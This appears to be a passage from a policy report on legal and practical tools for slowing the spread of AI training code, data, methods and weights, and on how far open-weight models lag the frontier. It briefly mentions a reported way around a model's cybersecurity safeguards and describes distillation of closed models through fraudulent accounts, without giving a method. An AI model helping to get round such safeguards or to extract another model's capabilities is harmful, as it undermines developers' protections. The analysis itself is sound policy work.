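An owner can usually take its own material outside export law by publishing it. A company that would need a licence to email its training code to a listed Chinese laboratory could post the same code on a public website without one. Export law is therefore a poor tool against diffusion cascades, because all four drivers on Cottier's list are public by definition.

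In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, about 300 times as many as GPT-3 took. The rule broadly exempted companies based in the United States and certain allied countries. It did not apply to open-weight models. It also excluded any closed model less powerful than the strongest open-weight one, since a foreign buyer would already have a substitute. It did not cover datasets, training code or method details. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime.

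### Scientific speech

The US Commerce Department could try to close the gap by requiring a licence to publish, but the First Amendment's protection of free speech would be an obstacle. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraint, where the government stops someone from publishing instead of punishing them afterwards.

The closest precedents come from encryption. In the 1990s, Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student, challenged rules that required him to get a licence before posting an encryption program's source code online. A federal appeals court ruled in 1999 that the code was speech and the licensing scheme an unconstitutional prior restraint. The court withdrew that ruling to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before the rehearing, so the ruling is not binding. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source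 code, but left a lower court to decide whether the export rules were valid. In 2001, a third court agreed that code is speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order was aimed at what the program did, not what it expressed.

The government has also persuaded a court at least once to block ordinary writing. In 1979, a federal judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case after others published similar information.

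These cases suggest that a paper explaining why a certain learning rate works has strong protection. Training code has some protection, but a court might allow a narrow restriction on what the code does. Protection for weights is the most doubtful, since they are billions of numbers that no person wrote or can read, and no court has settled their status. To suppress method details, a government would probably have to show a danger as specific as the one in the bomb case, and a list of hyperparameters is unlikely to meet that standard. The Constitution limits only the government, so a company may hold back its own papers. A government agency may also make secrecy a condition of paying researchers.

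### The directive of June 2026

The US Commerce Department tested a much broader use of export law on 12 June 2026, in a letter to Anthropic about two closed models. Fable 5 was on public sale with safeguards that blocked cybersecurity tasks. Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with some of the safeguards lifted, and Anthropic offered it only to selected organisations. The Commerce Secretary told Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to any foreign person anywhere, and threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, a Bloomberg report carried by Business Standard.

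According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. It covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at such short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone that day. The company understood that the government had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards, and objected that such a narrow flaw did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people.

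On 26 June, a second letter exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff from the requirement for Mythos 5. The Atlantic Council reports that Anthropic restored access on 1 July, after the government lifted the restrictions. The suspension lasted 19 days.

The Commerce Department relied on two powers, as Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* explains. One lets it place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets it tell a particular company that it needs a licence because an item might reach a foreign military-intelligence user. Lawyers call this notice an "is informed" letter. It takes effect without a public rule or comment period, and the government never published this one, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* notes.

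The legal theory was new in treating the model itself as the controlled item and in treating letting someone use it as an export, although the user receives only answers. Commerce had previously advised cloud companies that selling computing capacity over the internet was a service and not an export of the computer. No court had ruled on the theory by the time Commerce lifted the order.

If the theory holds, Commerce could also call it an export when a foreign researcher uses a dataset through structured access, or uses an unpublished training environment that runs as a remote service. A letter could also bar a company's foreign engineers from accessing the company's own training code, which might slow an American laboratory more than its rivals. The theory would not affect anything already public.

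It would also make compliance harder for customers. Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that a company might breach such an order without any foreigner logging in, if an internal tool automatically passes a foreign employee's request to the controlled model.

### Access through subsidiaries

After July, the government went back to letting companies decide whom to serve, and they have made different decisions about Chinese customers abroad. The Atlantic Council cites a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI and Google supplied AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. All three parent companies are on a Pentagon list of firms with likely ties to China's military. The sales were apparently legal, because the list restricts what the Pentagon may buy but doesn't stop American companies from selling to a subsidiary.

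Google allows use of its models in Singapore and Hong Kong under terms that forbid distillation, and OpenAI serves some Chinese-owned firms in places where it believes it can enforce its rules. In June 2026, OpenAI suspended users linked to Alibaba on suspicion of distillation.

Resale makes enforcement even harder, because a subsidiary or an unrelated reseller can pass on access to a model or just the model's answers. An Atlantic Council article compares the problem with the spyware trade. In 2013, governments in the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates export controls, agreed to control spyware. Vendors responded by setting up subsidiaries in countries with looser rules, which is how the Israeli company QuaDream reached European customers. The article recommends that sellers of AI access find out who ultimately owns their customers and resellers, and that regulators track the people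 who run restricted firms as well as the firms' names.

Those checks would probably catch a subsidiary that uses its parent's name. They would be less effective against 20,000 accounts opened under false identities, and they would not stop someone from buying conversation logs from an honest customer.

### Bills and sanctions against distillation

The main proposal in Congress is H.R. 8283, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. Representative Bill Huizenga introduced it on 15 April 2026 with John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China. According to its official title, the bill is meant to prevent foreign adversaries from "extracting key technical features" of closed American models.

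The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) defines a model extraction attack as the unauthorised extraction of a closed model's capabilities to build or improve another model, if the querying meets any one of three conditions:

- It gets round access controls, identity checks or geographic restrictions.
- It uses fraudulent or unauthorised credentials.
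- It violates terms of service that specifically forbid using outputs to train another model.

Officials may infer the purpose from circumstances such as the number of queries, coordinated accounts, or timing that matches another model's development. Training that follows the owner's terms is never an attack.

The third condition lets developers widen the definition by rewriting their terms of service, without any vote in Congress. The bill's "entities of concern" include any foreign person who conducts such an attack, so it isn't limited to China and Russia. A French start-up that paid for an account under its own name and trained a small model on a model's answers would qualify if the developer's terms forbade it, but an American start-up would not. The bill protects only closed models with American owners, so it wouldn't cover Thinking Machines' use of Kimi K2.5, which is neither closed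 nor American-owned.

As introduced, the bill would work in stages:

1. Within 180 days of enactment, the State Department and other agencies would finish identifying who has conducted attacks and who sells the fraudulent accounts.
2. The Commerce Department would report the findings to Congress within 210 days, and the State Department would keep a public list of attackers.
3. A committee of officials would vote on whether to add offenders to the Entity List.
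4. The president could freeze offenders' property in the United States and forbid Americans to deal with it, but would not have to.

The third stage refers to attacks identified in the routine reviews that follow the first assessment, so the required vote may not cover the campaigns that prompted the bill. Commerce can list the companies behind those campaigns under its existing powers, and the property sanctions would also apply to them.

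The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version of H.R. 8283 by 43 votes to 0, according to The Lobby's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), but the bill then seems to have stalled. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* said Congress might fold it into the annual defence bill. A Senate vote to begin debate on the defence bill failed on 14 July, and the House passed its version on 22 July, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. MeriTalk's summary of the technology provisions doesn't mention H.R. 8283, but the summary is selective. By mid-October the Senate's text was still the one its committee had approved, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (2026).

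Two members of the House introduced a milder bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act, on 22 October 2026. MeriTalk reports that it would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, work with companies to define distillation attacks and write voluntary standards for detecting and preventing them. The agency would have to start within 180 days of enactment, but the bill sets no deadline for finishing the standards. According to The Korea Times' *US bill names N. Korea, Iran among countries of concern*, the bill names China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba. Neither account mentions penalties. The bill might still be useful, since the hardest part of any rule against distillation is telling it apart from ordinary heavy use.

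The executive branch has mostly issued warnings. In an April 2026 memorandum, the White House promised to share information with developers and explore ways to hold distillers accountable. That month, the House China committee recommended that officials refer cases for prosecution and consider adding DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax to the Entity List, according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*. In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions after Moonshot released Kimi K3. No listing or sanction for distillation seems to have followed by 15 November, when Hansen (2026) was still calling for both the bill and Entity List action in a student article, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*.

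Putting a laboratory on the Commerce Department's Entity List restricts what American companies may send it but not what it can download. The department listed Zhipu, now called Z.AI, in January 2025 for allegedly helping China's military. Six months later the company released GLM-4.5, a strong open-weight model. The listing didn't stop the company from developing or distributing models, though it might have done better with unrestricted access to American technology.

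Blocking sanctions would do more damage, including to Americans. Just Security warns that they would affect payments, hosting and licensing, and raise hard questions for companies whose products run on Chinese open-weight models. The 1977 emergency-powers law behind such sanctions exempts "information or informational materials". Two federal courts relied on this exemption in 2020 when they blocked restrictions on TikTok, and a company that downloads weights or papers from a sanctioned laboratory could try the same argument.

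The article also cites research suggesting that other Chinese laboratories pick up distilled capabilities from a few companies' papers and open-weight releases. If that is right, sanctions on the companies doing the distilling would come too late to stop this further spread, and each open release would pass some of the benefit to laboratories that never used an American model.

In *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, Fedasiuk (2026) proposes sanctioning laboratories for industrial-scale fraud but not for distillation itself, because every AI developer uses distillation and a ban would be unenforceable. He thinks existing law provides the necessary powers, and that stopping the fraud would slow Chinese progress but not end it. Investigators can also prove the use of false identities more easily than they can prove what a model learned from a set of answers. The sanctions would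 not cover a paying customer who trains a competing model under a real name, so the developer would have to sue that customer.

Legal protection for sharing information could help developers defend themselves against distillation without punishing anybody. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are competitors, so their lawyers worry that exchanging information about customers could breach antitrust law. Just Security recommends that the government first state that narrow sharing about distillation is lawful, as US antitrust agencies did for sharing cybersecurity information in 2014, and then protect it permanently in statute.

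### Trade secrets and contracts

The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 already lets developers sue over the theft of information that is valuable because it is secret and that they have taken reasonable steps to protect. Training code, private datasets and unpublished hyperparameters can qualify. Taking a trade secret can also be a crime. In 2024, prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, with copying more than 500 confidential files about the chips and software in Google's AI supercomputers, and a jury convicted him in January 2026.

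Trade secret law protects only against improper means, such as theft, bribery, deception or breaking a promise of confidentiality, and it explicitly allows independent discovery and reverse engineering. The ByteDance-led team that worked out what was missing from R1's recipe therefore did nothing unlawful by experimenting with published methods. Publishing a method also ends its secrecy permanently, so if several companies are protecting the same method, the first to disclose it can destroy its value as a secret for all of them.

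Secrets are harder to protect when employees change jobs. Employees are not allowed to take files or specific secrets with them, but they can use their general skill and experience, and California voids nearly all agreements that would stop someone from joining a competitor. A useful setting that an engineer remembers might be a trade secret, but the former employer would struggle to prove that the new employer had used it.

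Trade-secret law is a poor fit for distillation. Huxiu's *对抗性蒸馏”成新风险，美国拟立法打击AI“薅羊毛* (2026), a Chinese analysis of the American debate, points out that a model's outputs are not usually trade secrets, and that a developer would struggle to prove how outputs contributed to a rival's abilities. One precedent that helps developers is *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), in which a company offered free life insurance quotes on its website and a competitor used a program to collect millions of them. A federal appeals court held that taking so much of the underlying database this way could be improper even though each quote was public. A developer might argue that 13 million answers reveal a model in the same way, though the answers resemble a copy of the model's weights much less than the quotes resembled a copy of the database.

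Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have contract terms that restrict the use of outputs to build competing models. But these terms bind only the people who accepted them, so they don't cover someone who downloads a public collection of ChatGPT conversations without agreeing to OpenAI's terms. Copyright also offers little protection, because American law doesn't protect text that a machine wrote without human authorship.

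Using fraudulent accounts may also violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. Enforcement is difficult because, as Huxiu notes, the people responsible are usually abroad, where American courts cannot arrest them or easily collect damages. These laws probably deter companies with American offices, customers or investors but do little against others.

### Duties to disclose

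Some governments try to keep artifacts from spreading, while others require developers to disclose information about them. The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, though developers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. It places two main duties on companies that develop closed models.

In the European Commission's template for the public summary of training content, developers list large public datasets, the main kinds of licensed and user data, and any commercially available models that generated synthetic data. For text they collected themselves, they identify the most important websites, defined as the top 10% of domains by amount of content. They only have to give the total amount of text as a range. The middle range runs from a billion to 10 trillion tokens, so two corpora in it could differ in size by a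 factor of 10,000.

The other is technical documentation, which developers must keep ready for regulators. It is much more detailed than the summary and covers the model's design, its training methods and the reasons for the main choices, how the developer selected and cleaned the data, and how much compute the training used. Regulators must keep it confidential. Developers of open-weight models are exempt from this duty unless the model is powerful enough to count as a systemic risk, but they must still publish the summary.

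California's AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI to post a description of their training data since January 2026. The description must give the sources or owners of the datasets, say whether they contain copyrighted or personal material, describe any cleaning, and state whether the developer used synthetic data. Only a high-level summary is required, and estimated ranges are allowed. The AI company xAI sued to block the law in December 2025, claiming among other things that it forces developers to give away trade secrets.

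An imitator learns little from either public summary. It can find out that a rival used Common Crawl, computer code and news sites, which it would have guessed, but not the proportions, which documents the developer discarded or how it wrote its synthetic text. Rediscovering those details takes weeks of trial runs. Cottier estimates that even a complete ready-made dataset would have saved EleutherAI only about four weeks, so a list of sources should save far less. The most useful entries are probably the names of specialised suppliers, since a competitor could approach them too.

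The confidential documentation, however, could considerably shorten an imitator's search for methods that work. Anyone who broke into a regulator's files could also obtain several companies' methods at once. Regulators can reduce that danger by asking for documents only when they need them and by reading the most sensitive ones on the developer's premises. The European rules seem compatible with slowing diffusion as long as the confidential documentation stays secret. They might also help against distillation, since a developer that trained on Claude's answers would have to admit it or lie to a regulator.

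### China's export rules

China also keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a permit. In August 2020, the government added several kinds of AI, including speech recognition and systems that recommend content based on personal data. Observers saw the addition of recommendation systems as a response to American pressure on ByteDance to sell TikTok. The catalogue was not written with large language models in mind, and the 2025 revision doesn't specifically list their weights.

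In practice, the Chinese government has let companies such as DeepSeek publish weights, methods and infrastructure code. It has shown more interest in the transfer of companies and people. In January 2026, the Ministry of Commerce said it would examine whether Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI agent company that had moved from China to Singapore, complied with China's export rules.

Even if a US law kept every useful American dataset and training library in the country, imitators could still use Chinese ones. The Chinese government could restrict these too if its companies took a clear lead and had more to lose, and it already has the legal means to do so.

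### Proposals for international limits on research

The most ambitious proposals would restrict AI research by international agreement. They mainly aim to stop anyone from building dangerously capable systems, which goes well beyond slowing the spread of existing models. But they have to deal with the same artifacts, because a limit on chips alone weakens each time somebody finds a way to train with fewer of them. If better methods halved the compute needed for a given ability every year (an invented rate), then after three years a fixed cap on compute would allow systems that would originally have needed eight times as much.

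Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, list the measures that various plans for a halt would need and rate how ready the technology is. A high rating means that no technical obstacle remains, and medium means that putting the measure into practice would take significant effort. Low means that not even a working prototype exists. These are the ratings for measures that bear on artifacts and research:

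| Measure | Readiness |
|---|---|
| Limiting the release of open-weight models | High |
| Structured access | High |
| Tracking key researchers | High |
| Securing algorithmic secrets | Medium |
| Defining and banning dangerous lines of algorithmic research | Medium |
| Monitoring researchers' computers and work | Medium |
| Models that nobody can fine-tune for dangerous purposes | Low |
| Models that run only on particular hardware | Low |

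The ratings cover technology but not politics, which is why tracking individual scientists scores so well. The three authors call the assessments preliminary. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that considers advanced AI an extinction risk. They consider limits on open release and better security essential to most of the plans, because nobody can control a model that has already spread widely.

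Scher asks how governments could check that others were obeying a ban on research. His framework is a draft agreement that he and several colleagues published in 2025. It would ban research likely to advance the most capable models. It might also ban research into better AI chips and into training a model across many scattered sites, since scattered training would help a secret project hide its chips. Companies such as OpenAI could keep selling the models they already had. Scher deliberately leaves the exact boundary of the ban open, although it greatly affects verification. Inspectors can easily check a ban on all large training runs, but a ban on "novel" methods requires them to judge what is new.

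He lists 28 measures, which fall into four groups:

- To find secret projects, governments would rely on whistleblowers, intelligence agencies, interviews and search warrants. Whistleblowers could get money, anonymity and asylum for their families. The US financial regulator already pays informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.
- Known AI companies would have resident auditors, as every American nuclear power plant has had since 1978, and would submit research plans in advance and results before publication. An AI system could read a company's code and report only suspected violations, which would protect its other secrets.
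- At known data centres, inspectors would review the code and data behind large training runs.
- To stop knowledge from spreading, companies would secure the algorithms and data they already have, along with any models able to do AI research by themselves.

Reviewing training runs seems the most promising of these measures for controlling artifacts, because it doesn't depend on keeping a method secret. A hidden laboratory that discovered a much more efficient training method would still need thousands of chips to take full advantage of it, and the agreement would put nearly all clusters of that size under inspection. Inspectors would see an unfamiliar method in the code and stop the run. A group with enough hidden chips would escape this check.

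Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem. Many of the innovations in Barnett's catalogue needed no more compute than eight H100s can supply in four days, and a cluster that small cannot be detected reliably. For now, a secret project would also need rare experts. Scher estimates that there are thousands or tens of thousands of them worldwide, few enough for governments to track. Once AI systems can do the research, a hidden group would need only the chips and a copy of a capable model.

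Algorithms and data are hard to control for different reasons. An algorithmic secret may be small enough to remember, so security would slow its spread but would not give other governments continuing assurance that nobody had it. Violations involving data are hard to recognise. An inspector may be able to confirm which text a company trained on, using techniques that still need development, but must then decide whether that text is a forbidden kind of improvement. Scher suggests cruder limits that are easier to check, such as a maximum share of AI-generated text. To prevent models from becoming good enough to automate research, an agreement might allow no more than 5% of training data to be code. This limit would also make the models much less useful to programmers.

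Scher expects that making the research a crime would deter most people. He guesses that effort on frontier research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. He also acknowledges the risk that governments would use the same surveillance for political repression or to suppress legitimate science.

Existing agreements offer only limited precedents. The Wassenaar Arrangement's controls on spyware apply in dozens of countries, but China isn't a member, and the arrangement's general rules exempt technology in the public domain and basic scientific research, much as American law does. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member demand an inspection at short notice anywhere in another member's territory, but no country has used this right. Scher points to the US Atomic Energy Act as a precedent for keeping ideas secret. The act treats information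 about the design of nuclear weapons as classified from the moment someone thinks of it, and the US government relied on it in the case against *The Progressive*.

An international agreement wouldn't remove the constitutional problem in the United States, because the Supreme Court held in *Reid v. Covert* (1957) that a treaty can't override the Constitution. An American researcher could still challenge a ban on publishing AI methods, even if every other country had signed the agreement. Restrictions on large training runs would be much easier to defend in court, since they regulate what people do with chips and leave them free to write about it.

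## Who is delayed, and at what cost

EleutherAI, Meta and BigScience all published models partly because OpenAI had kept GPT-3's weights to itself. Meta's researchers wrote in the OPT-175B paper that restricted access had held back work on problems such as bias and toxicity. BigScience presented BLOOM as a way to extend full use of such models beyond a few industrial laboratories. EleutherAI also wanted to make safety research on large models possible. One developer's secrecy can therefore lead others to publish sooner, and an estimate of how much that secrecy slows diffusion should subtract this effect. Nobody has measured the effect, and Meta might have released a model anyway.

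One capable publisher can undo the restraint of many developers. Suppose ten developers can each build a similar model, and each has a 90% chance of keeping it closed. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten keep it closed is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. These figures are invented, and real developers' decisions aren't independent, because they watch each other. But when nine hold back, the tenth has more to gain by publishing, because it attracts everyone who wants an open model.

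aiproem, in *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs*, relays one account of how this works in China. DeepSeek releases a base model close to the frontier, and other laboratories close the remaining gap through post-training. The account is second-hand and probably too simple, since Moonshot pretrained Kimi K2 itself. If it is even partly right, restraint by the other laboratories would achieve little while DeepSeek kept publishing. The Atlantic Council similarly warns that restrictions binding only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accomplish little if Chinese laboratories can get round them through subsidiaries abroad.

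In 2022, Cottier expected the push for openness to continue for at least five years. He was 70% confident that at least one developer willing to spread its models deliberately would stay within a year of the state of the art, and 80% confident that groups with less money would stay frustrated enough to create demand for such releases. He thought this source of diffusion would more likely than not shrink after those five years, either because the leaders would be too far ahead to copy or because the publishers would decide release had become too risky.

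The forecast has been largely accurate so far, though the main publishers have changed. Cottier's example of a publisher was Meta, but Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, lists Meta's Muse Spark of April 2026 as available only through an interface. The strongest open-weight models now come from Chinese companies such as Moonshot and Z.ai. These companies have reasons to publish besides other developers' secrecy. For example, Commey notes that China's 2025 action plan on AI governance calls for cross-border open-source communities.

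Early signs also suggest that publishers are becoming more cautious. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 because of the cybersecurity risk and planned to release them about two weeks after launch. Epoch AI has since tested GLM-5.3 as an open-weight model, so Z.ai delayed the release but did not cancel it.

### How far behind open-weight models are

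In May 2026, Epoch AI used an index that combines many benchmarks to estimate that the best open-weight models had been four months behind the best closed ones, on average, since January. For each day, it took the best open-weight model and found the last date on which the leading model had not been significantly better. This test favors open-weight models, because they only had to come out ahead in 5% of the re-estimates made by resampling the benchmark scores.

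When Epoch AI required the open model to score higher outright, the average lag grew to six months. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, for instance, scored 151.6 on its release in April 2026, below the 153.5 that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored five months earlier. The average score gap was 8 points (90% interval 7 to 11), about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

The true lag is probably longer. Epoch AI points out that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers work harder to raise scores on public ones. Closed developers also don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models?* concludes that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that applies to Epoch AI's index, the lag is closer to eight months than four.

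For misuse, skill at hacking matters more than a general index. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models' hacking skill with 70 short tasks and with simulated company networks that a model has to break into. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, estimates that open-weight models lag the frontier by four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. On the short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. In a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older than itself. AISI treats the simulated networks as weaker evidence because it has few of them.

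AISI also warns that its result doesn't predict whether open models will soon match the large jump that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. Early evidence suggests this will take a while. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) places Kimi K3 well below the newest closed models. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch's cyber index, six to seven months behind. That figure doesn't necessarily mean the gap is widening, since AISI and Epoch AI use different tests.

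Evaluators also disagree about how capable individual models are. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that two security companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, found GLM-5.2 on par with leading American models at investigating attacks and finding flaws. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged it significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. Both assessments may be right, because a test that several models do well on can't show which would do better on harder tasks.

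Publishing a model's weights also doesn't let everyone use them immediately. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips to run it, as Commey notes. A government could run it the same day, while a small hospital would have to pay somebody else to host it or wait for a smaller model. That wait may be short, since Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the performance of frontier models within a year.

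### Why the lag does not measure secrecy

A four-month lag reflects differences in chips and staff as well as anything the leading companies keep secret. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Companies with so much less compute would probably trail even if they had all of Anthropic's data and code. Epoch AI also found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14, but American limits on chip exports presumably account for part of that gap.

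Open-weight developers' current lag is a rough upper limit on how much present secrecy delays them. Stricter controls could cause a longer delay, because these developers still rely on a great deal of published software and research and would fall further behind without it.

The trend in the lag is also ambiguous. On AISI's tests, the lag shrank while leading American companies were disclosing less about their methods, which suggests that secrecy was not enough to stop rivals from narrowing the gap. But distillation or better access to chips could have hidden any delay that secrecy caused. Graphistry suggested that GLM-5.2 might be a distillation of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, a claim that Axios treats as unproven.

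Cases where one artifact is missing and little else changes would be more informative. The ByteDance-led team's two months of work on R1's missing details comes close, but it involves only one method and one well-equipped team.

### Attackers and defenders

Even an accurate estimate of the average delay doesn't show who is delayed. Commey compares two groups that want a withheld model: sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies and organised criminals, and the many scattered people who defend computer systems. Each group finds a substitute at its own constant rate λ, the sum of the rates for all its routes to one. Commey then calculates each group's expected access, giving later access less weight. With a discount rate of 0.35 a year, access a year from now is worth about 70% as much as access today.

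Suppose a group gets a substitute at time T and keeps it. With discount rate ρ, its access is worth:

∫ from T to ∞ of e^(−ρt) dt = e^(−ρT) ÷ ρ

T is uncertain, so the next step is to average e^(−ρT) over all the times at which the group might succeed:

∫ from 0 to ∞ of λe^(−λT) × e^(−ρT) dT = λ ÷ (λ + ρ)

Dividing by ρ gives what Commey calls the group's exposure:

exposure = λ ÷ [ρ × (λ + ρ)]

The fraction λ ÷ (λ + ρ) always rises with λ. Restriction therefore gives attackers more discounted access than defenders exactly when attackers find substitutes faster, whatever the discount rate. Commey's illustrative rates, 0.95 a year for attackers and 0.70 for defenders, give these results:

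| | Sophisticated attackers | Defenders |
|---|---|---|
| Average wait for a substitute | 12.6 months | 17.1 months |
| Discounted access under restriction | 2.09 years | 1.90 years |
| Discounted access after immediate release | 2.86 years | 2.86 years |
| Gain from release | 0.77 years | 0.95 years |
| Chance of still having no substitute after one year | 39% | 50% |

Restriction delays both attackers and defenders, but the defenders lose more. The attackers' advantage is only 0.18 discounted years. That figure depends on rates that Commey chose for illustration and nobody has measured, and on the assumption that both groups find the model equally useful. After one year, release would add more to the attackers' expected capability than to the defenders' if the model were at least 29% more useful for attack than for defence.

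Commey does not conclude that developers should release everything. Opportunistic attackers lack the skill or money to steal or copy a model, so without a release their rate of obtaining one is close to zero. A release therefore gives them nearly the full benefit of having the model. Commey also counts the irreversibility of release as a separate one-time loss.

When Commey includes these factors, the best policy, even at the rates in the table, is to give the model to selected defenders first and publish it with safeguards 1.72 years later. Immediate release with safeguards comes second, permanent control third, and release with minimal restrictions last. That delay is close to the two-year maximum he allowed, so he warns against treating it as a recommendation.

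Commey also tried 2,048 other combinations of assumptions. Immediate release with safeguards did best in 43.6% of them, a head start for defenders did best in 31.3%, and permanent control did best in 18.3%. Permanent control did best in 2.5% of cases when opportunistic misuse was in the lowest quarter of its range, and in 38.2% when it was in the highest quarter. These shares aren't probabilities, and the share for permanent control moved between 7.7% and 32.3% when Commey narrowed or widened the ranges of his assumptions.

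A head start helps only if the selected defenders finish their work before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders deploy protection at rate μ, attackers find substitutes at rate λ, and the head start lasts τ years, then:

chance of success = μ ÷ (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

With Commey's main values for defenders' speed (μ = 2.5) and attackers' speed (λ = 0.95), a one-year head start succeeds 70% of the time and a three-month head start succeeds 42% of the time. If defenders are slow (μ = 0.5) and attackers are fast (λ = 4), a one-year head start succeeds only 11% of the time.

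### What carries over to artifacts

Commey's model is about weights, but its exposure formula would also work for a dataset or a training library, as long as each group finds a replacement at a roughly constant rate. The formula would then measure access to the dataset or library, which is useful only to someone who has everything else needed to train a model.

A petty criminal can misuse a model within hours of downloading its weights, but can do nothing with training software such as Megatron-LM without a large cluster of chips. Publishing training software therefore leads directly to almost none of the opportunistic misuse that is a major argument against releasing weights. It leads to such misuse indirectly if another group uses the software to train a dangerous model and publishes the weights. Most defenders don't train large models either, so they too gain mainly from models that others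 build.

Withholding software directly affects organisations that train models. Cottier estimates that leading developers lose very little time without published code and that volunteer groups lose the most. A state laboratory with its own engineers would probably lose little time too, so restrictions on general training software seem likely to delay universities more than the states that people worry about. But withholding data on dangerous subjects could delay even a state, which may need years of experiments to replace it.

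The concern that publication can't be undone applies only partly to AI materials. People keep copies of withdrawn datasets, but a training library loses much of its value when new chips arrive. Publishing a library too early therefore does less lasting harm than publishing measurements of a dangerous virus, which stay accurate indefinitely.

### Safety research and reproducibility

Few developers release training data and code along with their weights, as Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* notes. Restricting the release of data and code would therefore have little effect on most open-weight companies. It would most affect the few projects that publish everything, many of which do so for research.

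Some safety research, including part of the work of AISI's own Model Transparency team, needs model weights. Other research also needs the training data. EleutherAI's Pythia project, for example, trained 16 models of up to 12 billion parameters on The Pile, with the text in the same order for each, and published 154 versions of every model, saved during training. Researchers can use these to check what text a model had been trained on before it memorised a passage or developed a bias, which they couldn't do with only a finished model whose training data is secret.

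Supporters of restriction can reply that developers should let vetted researchers do such work under supervision. This would work fairly well for experiments on a finished model, which need little compute. It would work badly for studies that train many models from scratch, because the developer would have to supply the chips as well as the data, and might not like the research question. Exempting small research models such as Pythia would be simpler, since they add almost nothing to what an imitator can already get.

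Secrecy also makes published results harder to check. OpenAI reported in the GPT-3 paper that a bug had left some benchmark questions in the training data, and that retraining the model would have cost too much. OpenAI estimated how this affected the scores, but outsiders could not repeat the analysis because they did not have the dataset.

An approved auditor could have searched the data for the test questions and reported how many appeared, without taking a copy. That count reveals little to an imitator, so vetted access should work well for this kind of check. It is less useful when the doubt is about the training method. Someone has to run the method to find out whether it produces the claimed result, and fewer people can test it independently if only approved people may see it.

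### Outside scrutiny

In December 2023, a researcher at Stanford reported that LAION-5B, an open collection of links to billions of images, included links to more than 1,000 verified images of child sexual abuse. Developers had already used the collection to train image generators. LAION, the non-profit behind it, took it offline and published a cleaned version in 2024. Publishing the dataset had helped spread the links, but it also let an outsider find them. Outsiders cannot search a company's closed dataset in the same way.

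Vetted access would allow such searches only if the company handed over complete data. In 2021, Facebook admitted that data it had given to approved academics left out about half of its American users. An Italian researcher noticed the problem by comparing the data with a report Facebook had published. Without that report, approved researchers might have kept using the faulty data for years.

An independent body could choose the researchers, which would stop a company from picking friendly ones. But the body could not tell whether the data was complete unless it had the power to inspect the company's systems. Under voluntary programmes, the company being examined decides whether to give complete access. A law that required complete access and punished companies for withholding data would make vetted access a much stronger reply.

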